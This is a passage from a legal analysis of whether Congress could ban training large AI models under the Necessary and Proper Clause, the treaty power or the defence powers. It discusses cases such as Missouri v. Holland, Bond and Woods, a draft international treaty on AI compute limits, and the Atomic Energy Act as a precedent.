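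The government could also lose narrowly, if the Court agrees that forbidding people to make a product is not a way of taxing it. This reasoning would not carry over easily to a training ban. A tax needs something to tax, so a ban on production works against it, at least directly. But the Court has long accepted that regulating commerce can include prohibition, and a ban on training certain models would serve a law meant to keep them off the market. The Fifth Circuit recognised this difference between the powers when it quoted Roberts's statement in *NFIB* that the taxing power gives Congress less control over behaviour than the commerce power does.

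The Fifth Circuit's reasoning about "proper" is easier to apply to AI. The court worried that the government's argument had no limit and would let Congress forbid almost anything people do at home. A hobbyist could raise the same objection to a ban with a low threshold, but the objection would be weak if the threshold were 10^26 operations, which nobody could reach at home.

A narrow loss might also revive the commerce argument. The Court would probably send Ream's case back to the Sixth Circuit, where the government had already made that argument. If the government renewed it, the Sixth Circuit would have to decide whether Congress can ban home distilling to protect its regulation of the liquor market. That decision would be much more relevant to a hobbyist's training run than a ruling on taxes would.

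### If the Court defers to Congress

The government has asked for a broader ruling. It argues that once a law is genuinely designed to serve a listed power, only Congress can decide how necessary the law is. If the Court agreed, the government would have less to prove about AI and could rely on reasonable predictions about leaks and evasion. The Court would also have accepted a fairly long chain of effects, in which fewer home stills lead to more purchases of taxed spirits, which raise more revenue.

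The ruling would matter most in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. The Fifth Circuit said in *McNutt* that *Comstock* did not add a rational-basis test to the clause, and lower courts in those states must follow that view unless the Supreme Court rejects it. The private foundation in Texas that trains a model for its own research would therefore have good reason to sue there. A broad ruling for Congress would remove much of the advantage of suing there.

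A ruling that defers to Congress on means would not remove the need for a wider market regulation, which statute A lacks. It also would not settle whether the ban on AI training is "proper." If the ruling relied heavily on *Felsenheld*, a court could read it as a ruling about taxed goods.

### If the Court asks for a closer fit

The Court could instead require the government to provide evidence that the home ban itself helps collect the tax, or to explain why licensing home distillers would not be enough. Either requirement would make a training ban harder to defend wherever it depends on the Necessary and Proper Clause. The company that sells its model nationwide would hardly benefit, since the power to regulate its training does not depend on the clause. The university would benefit most, because the result would become uncertain even under statute B.

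McNutt was willing to get a permit and pay the tax, and the Fifth Circuit saw no reason to treat him differently from a commercial distiller. The university could make a similar argument by offering to register its training runs and admit inspectors. The government's best answer in *McNutt* is that homes are hard to search. A university computing centre is much easier to inspect, so the government would need another reason for a ban, such as the risk that someone copies the weights between inspections.

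*Raich* would remain precedent unless the Supreme Court overruled it. Lower courts must follow a precedent that directly controls a case, even if later decisions have weakened its reasoning. Judges would therefore have to decide whether a private training run is enough like home-grown marijuana for *Raich* to control. The justices would also still have Ream's petition, and a majority that had just tightened the test in a tax case might be willing to use the petition to reconsider *Raich*.

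## Could a treaty or the defence powers support the ban instead of commerce?

The Necessary and Proper Clause applies to every federal power, so the government could defend a training ban as part of a treaty or a defence programme instead of a regulation of commerce. Either argument would help most with statute A, the hypothetical stand-alone ban, because there is no market regulation for that ban to protect.

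### *Missouri v. Holland*

Under Article II of the Constitution, the President can make treaties if two-thirds of the senators present agree. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Missouri v. Holland* (1920) shows how much a treaty can add to the powers of Congress. In 1913 Congress passed a law regulating the hunting of migratory birds, but two federal district courts held that Congress had no power to pass it. The United States then made a treaty with Great Britain, acting for Canada, to protect birds that crossed the border. Congress carried out the treaty with a 1918 statute that banned killing, capturing or selling the birds except as federal regulations allowed. Missouri sued to stop a federal game warden, Ray Holland, from enforcing the statute.

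The Court upheld the statute by seven votes to two. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that if the treaty was valid, "there can be no dispute about the validity of the statute" as a necessary and proper means of carrying out the government's powers. He thought a treaty might allow Congress to address urgent national problems that it had no power to address alone.

Holmes stressed that the birds were only briefly in any one state, and that the country could protect them only by acting with another country. The first point applies poorly to AI, because model weights on a Texas university's disks may never leave the state. The second applies better, because an American ban leaves foreign developers free to continue. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused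 alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months.

Under *Holland*, a university could not escape a training ban by showing that its research is not commerce. If the treaty required each country to stop all training above a threshold, the ban would carry out that promise, and the government would not need to show that private models end up in a market. Two federal appeals courts relied on *Holland* to uphold a law against hostage-taking that carried out an international convention. In *Raich*, non-parties urged the Supreme Court to uphold the marijuana ban as a way of carrying out a 1961 drug treaty, but the Court relied on the commerce power.

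Even if a treaty supported the ban, a university could still challenge it under the First and Fifth Amendments. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), the Court refused to let agreements with Britain and Japan deprive American civilians of a jury trial. The form of the agreement could also matter, because *Holland* concerned a treaty that the Senate had approved by a two-thirds vote. It is less clear that an AI agreement could add to Congress's powers if both chambers approved it by ordinary majorities, as they often do for trade deals.

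### The poisoning in *Bond*

The Supreme Court had a chance to reconsider *Holland* in *Bond v. United States* (2014). Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her husband had made her closest friend, Myrlinda Haynes, pregnant. Hoping to give Haynes a rash, Bond stole an arsenic compound from her employer, bought another toxic chemical on Amazon, and went to Haynes's home at least 24 times to spread them on her car door, mailbox and doorknob. Haynes usually saw the chemicals and avoided them, but she once burned her thumb, which she rinsed with water.

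Federal prosecutors charged Bond with stealing mail and with using a chemical weapon. The second charge came under the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, which carries out a treaty that 190 countries had joined. The act covers any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals, unless someone intends it for a peaceful purpose. A court sentenced Bond to six years in prison. The government had given up any argument that the commerce power supported the act, so her constitutional challenge was about whether the treaty did.

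All nine justices voted to overturn the chemical weapons conviction, but six did not decide what Congress may do under a treaty. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that courts should not read a federal statute as covering purely local crimes unless Congress has clearly indicated that it does. He found no such indication, even though the statute defined "chemical weapon" very broadly. He reasoned that nobody would ordinarily call Bond's chemicals a chemical weapon. On the government's reading, he added, a parent who thought of poisoning the children's goldfish with vinegar would be guilty of a serious federal crime.

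Justice Scalia thought the statute plainly covered Bond, so he went on to the constitutional question and concluded that *Holland* was wrong. If *Holland* were right, he wrote, Congress would be "only one treaty away from acquiring a general police power". His example was a hypothetical treaty with Latvia in which both countries promised to ban guns near schools. Under *Holland*, such a treaty would let Congress reenact the law the Court struck down in *Lopez*. Scalia also relied on Marshall's rule about great powers.

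Justice Thomas joined that opinion and wrote another about the treaty power. He argued that it covers dealings with other nations, such as peace, alliances and trade, and does not let the government regulate purely domestic affairs. He quoted Madison, who said the object of treaties is "the regulation of intercourse with foreign nations". Justice Alito wrote separately that treaties should be limited to matters of legitimate international concern, which he thought included true chemical weapons but not Bond's assault.

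A US-China treaty to limit dangerous AI would probably satisfy Alito, and it would resemble the arms agreements countries have made for a century. Thomas might still object to applying it to a university with no foreign connections. In *Bond v. United States and Congress's Role in Implementing Treaties*, Dodge (2014) counts only three justices who would have had courts enforce limits on the treaty power, and only two who would have denied Congress the power to carry out treaties, so *Holland* still binds lower courts.

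### The power "to make Treaties"

Scalia took his main argument from the law professor Nicholas Rosenkranz, whose *Executing the Treaty Power* (2005) read the Necessary and Proper Clause together with the clause on treaties. On this reading, Congress may carry into execution the President's power "to make Treaties", so it may help the President make them, for example by paying for negotiators or for research into whether a treaty is wise. Rosenkranz argues that once the treaty is made, Congress needs some other power to do what the treaty promises.

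This matters only for non-self-executing treaties, which need legislation to take effect as domestic law. A treaty against training advanced AI would almost certainly be one, since courts expect Congress to define federal crimes. Rosenkranz also points out that Missouri never raised his argument in *Holland*. The state attacked the treaty, and Holmes upheld the statute in one sentence without citing any authority.

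The text gives Rosenkranz some support, but his reading has an odd result. The President and Senate could make a binding promise on a subject outside Congress's other powers, and Congress could fund the negotiations but could not pass the laws needed to carry out the promise. The government argued in *Bond* that this limit might make other countries trust American promises less. History also counts against his reading, because there was no serious controversy from the founding until *Holland* over whether Congress could carry out treaties, and the Court had endorsed the power unanimously in *Neely v. Henkel* (1901). Scalia answered that *Neely*, like *Holland*, gave no reasoning.

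Posner, in *Bond v. United States*, objects that Scalia could not name a treaty that the government had made to escape constitutional limits. Countries rarely have a reason to make treaties about each other's internal affairs, which is why the United States has no treaty with Latvia about guns in schools. This is a fair answer to the fear of abuse, but it does not settle what the Constitution means. A treaty with China that limited both countries' AI developers would have an obvious international purpose. If the only other party were a small country with no AI industry, a judge might suspect that the government wanted the treaty mainly for its effect at home.

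If the Court adopted Scalia's view, a treaty would not support statute A. Congress would have to use its own powers, which Scalia called "quite robust", and the statute would again depend on the commerce power and his reasoning in *Raich*.

### What a treaty might require

No treaty in force bans superintelligence or limits the size of training runs. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published a full draft of such a treaty in November 2025. They accepted that governments did not yet have the political will to adopt it.

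Scher and colleagues' draft would have the United States and China lead a coalition of countries. Each member would have to ban anyone in its jurisdiction from using more than 10^24 operations to train a new model, or more than 10^23 to train an existing one further. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Members would also have to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 in total in 2025) into monitored facilities within 120 days.

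These duties apply whether or not the trainer sells anything, so a university would need permission even for training runs well below the banned size. The coalition's technical body could allow exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. To meet these terms, Congress would need to create crimes, require owners to register their chips and let foreign inspectors into private buildings. The draft would also restrict some AI research, and American courts would probably examine that restriction under the First Amendment.

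Scher and colleagues cite the 1998 chemical weapons act, the statute in *Bond*, as precedent. The act shows that Congress can impose treaty duties on private industry, though courts may read such a statute narrowly even when its definitions are broad, as *Bond* shows. Their other example, the amendment of the Clean Air Act after the treaty on ozone-depleting substances, is safer because Congress could regulate those chemicals as commerce.

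An AI statute could raise the same problem as the statute in *Bond* if it defined superintelligence too broadly. The draft treaty assumes that any unauthorised development above its limits is aimed at superintelligence. If Congress copied that rule, a prosecutor could charge a university with developing superintelligence for training a large weather model. The court might then decide that no ordinary speaker would use the word that way. Congress could reduce the risk by banning training runs above a stated number of operations and saying that the ban covers activity within a single state, research and private use, and people who sell nothing.

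The government would still have some arguments if the text were less clear. Roberts was protecting the states' traditional role in punishing ordinary crimes such as assault, and no state has a long tradition of prosecuting people for training AI. He also wrote that states had not traditionally been left to deal alone with acts that could cause mass suffering. A clear statement would still be useful, although it would also remove a court's easiest way to avoid deciding whether *Holland* was right.

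A treaty may be a poor foundation for a permanent ban. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that most proposals to limit AI development treat the limits as temporary. He recommends limits for a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set conditions for relaxing them. He would also let countries withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. If the United States withdrew, a ban that depended only on the treaty would lose its constitutional support, and Congress would need another power to keep it.

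The politics are also unfavourable. Roll Call reported that President Trump repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI at the UN General Assembly in September 2026. He also said that week that whoever wins superintelligence wins. The Sanders and Casar bill would direct its new department to pursue international agreements against superintelligence, but the treaty power cannot support the bill until such a treaty is made.

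### Rent control after the war

The defence powers do not depend on another country's agreement. Congress can declare war, raise armies and maintain a navy, and the Necessary and Proper Clause lets it do a great deal at home to support these powers. In *Woods v. Cloyd W. Miller Co.* (1948), the Supreme Court upheld a rent control law that Congress had passed in 1947, after the fighting in the Second World War had stopped. President Truman had declared hostilities over at the end of 1946, but the formal state of war continued.

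The Court upheld the law unanimously. Justice William Douglas reasoned that Congress could deal with the effects of a war after the fighting ended. The war had caused the housing shortage, he wrote, because builders had put up fewer homes and millions of veterans were returning. The Court had said much the same in 1919, when it upheld a ban on selling liquor that Congress had passed ten days after the armistice. Douglas added that a law's validity does not depend on whether Congress names the power it is using. The government could therefore defend an AI statute under the defence powers even if its text mentioned only commerce.

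*Woods* gives much less support to a peacetime ban. Douglas recognised that wars affect the economy for years, and that if Congress could use the war power to address all those effects, that power might override the other limits on Congress. Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result but complained that the government relied on an "undefined and undefinable" war power. Nobody doubted that the war had happened or that houses were scarce, whereas a training ban would respond to a war or attack that might never come.

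### The monopoly on fissionable material

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is a closer precedent because Congress meant it to last. The act gave a new Atomic Energy Commission ownership of all fissionable material in the country, meaning the enriched uranium or plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. It also forbade private people to produce this material without authority, whether or not they intended to sell it or take it across a state line. Congress declared that developing atomic energy was subject to the "paramount objective" of the common defence and security.

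The act had something like a compute threshold. Researchers could own production facilities that were too small to make enough material for a bomb within a reasonable time. An AI law could similarly allow small training runs and ban those large enough to produce a model with serious military uses. The comparison depends on knowing how large that is. Physicists knew roughly how much plutonium a bomb needed, but nobody can reliably say how many operations it takes to train a dangerous model.

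The government had also developed the bomb itself in a secret wartime programme, so the act mostly kept in public hands what the government already held, whereas private companies developed advanced AI and sell it to the public. Congress later loosened the monopoly. It let companies run reactors under licence in 1954, when it also declared that nuclear materials affect interstate commerce, and it allowed private ownership of the materials in 1964. The Supreme Court does not appear to have ruled on whether the defence powers alone could support the original monopoly, so the act is good evidence of what Congress has thought it could do but weaker evidence of what a court would accept.

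### Frazier's argument from national security

Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, argues that AI's threats to security and economic stability put frontier models "squarely and exclusively" under national authority. In testimony to a House subcommittee in September 2025, he gave the example of AI that makes biological weapons easier to create, and cited Hamilton's defence of broad federal military powers in *Federalist No. 23* (Frazier, 2025). He repeats the argument in *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority* and adds that a lab cannot afford a separate training run for each state's rules.

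Frazier argued against state laws on AI development and did not propose a federal ban. He wants governments to protect people mainly where they use AI, while Congress sets the direction and pace of development. His argument shows why a single national rule might be better than fifty, but he does not identify the power that would let Congress forbid a university to train a model for its own research. The joint dissenters in *NFIB* insisted that Congress does not gain power over a problem just because states would handle it badly.

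*Federalist No. 23* supports the defence argument less than it first seems to. Hamilton wrote that the powers needed for the common defence should have no limits, because nobody can foresee every danger. But the powers he listed were raising armies, building fleets, making rules for both, directing their operations and supporting them. The Constitution refers to the "common Defence" in the clause on taxes and spending, which lets Congress pay for defence but gives it no general power to regulate private people for the sake of security.

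To defend a permanent ban, the government would therefore have to connect it to one of the military powers. It could argue that models above the threshold are weapons in practice, or that an enemy could steal them and use them against American forces. Courts usually defer to the government on military questions, and evidence about cyberattacks or biological weapons would help its case more than a general warning about catastrophe. The government would also have to explain why securing the weights would not be enough, and why the ban had to cover models with no military use, such as the university's weather model.

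A ban with no end date would also be harder to defend if the government justified it as a response to an emergency. In *Chastleton Corp. v. Sinclair* (1924), a dispute about rent control in Washington after the First World War, Holmes wrote for the Court that a law that depends on an emergency may stop being valid when the emergency ends. The government would do better to argue that the technology itself is dangerous, as Congress believed fissionable material was. Congress could strengthen that argument by reviewing the ban every few years and renewing it only on new evidence, since methods of securing or controlling advanced models might improve.
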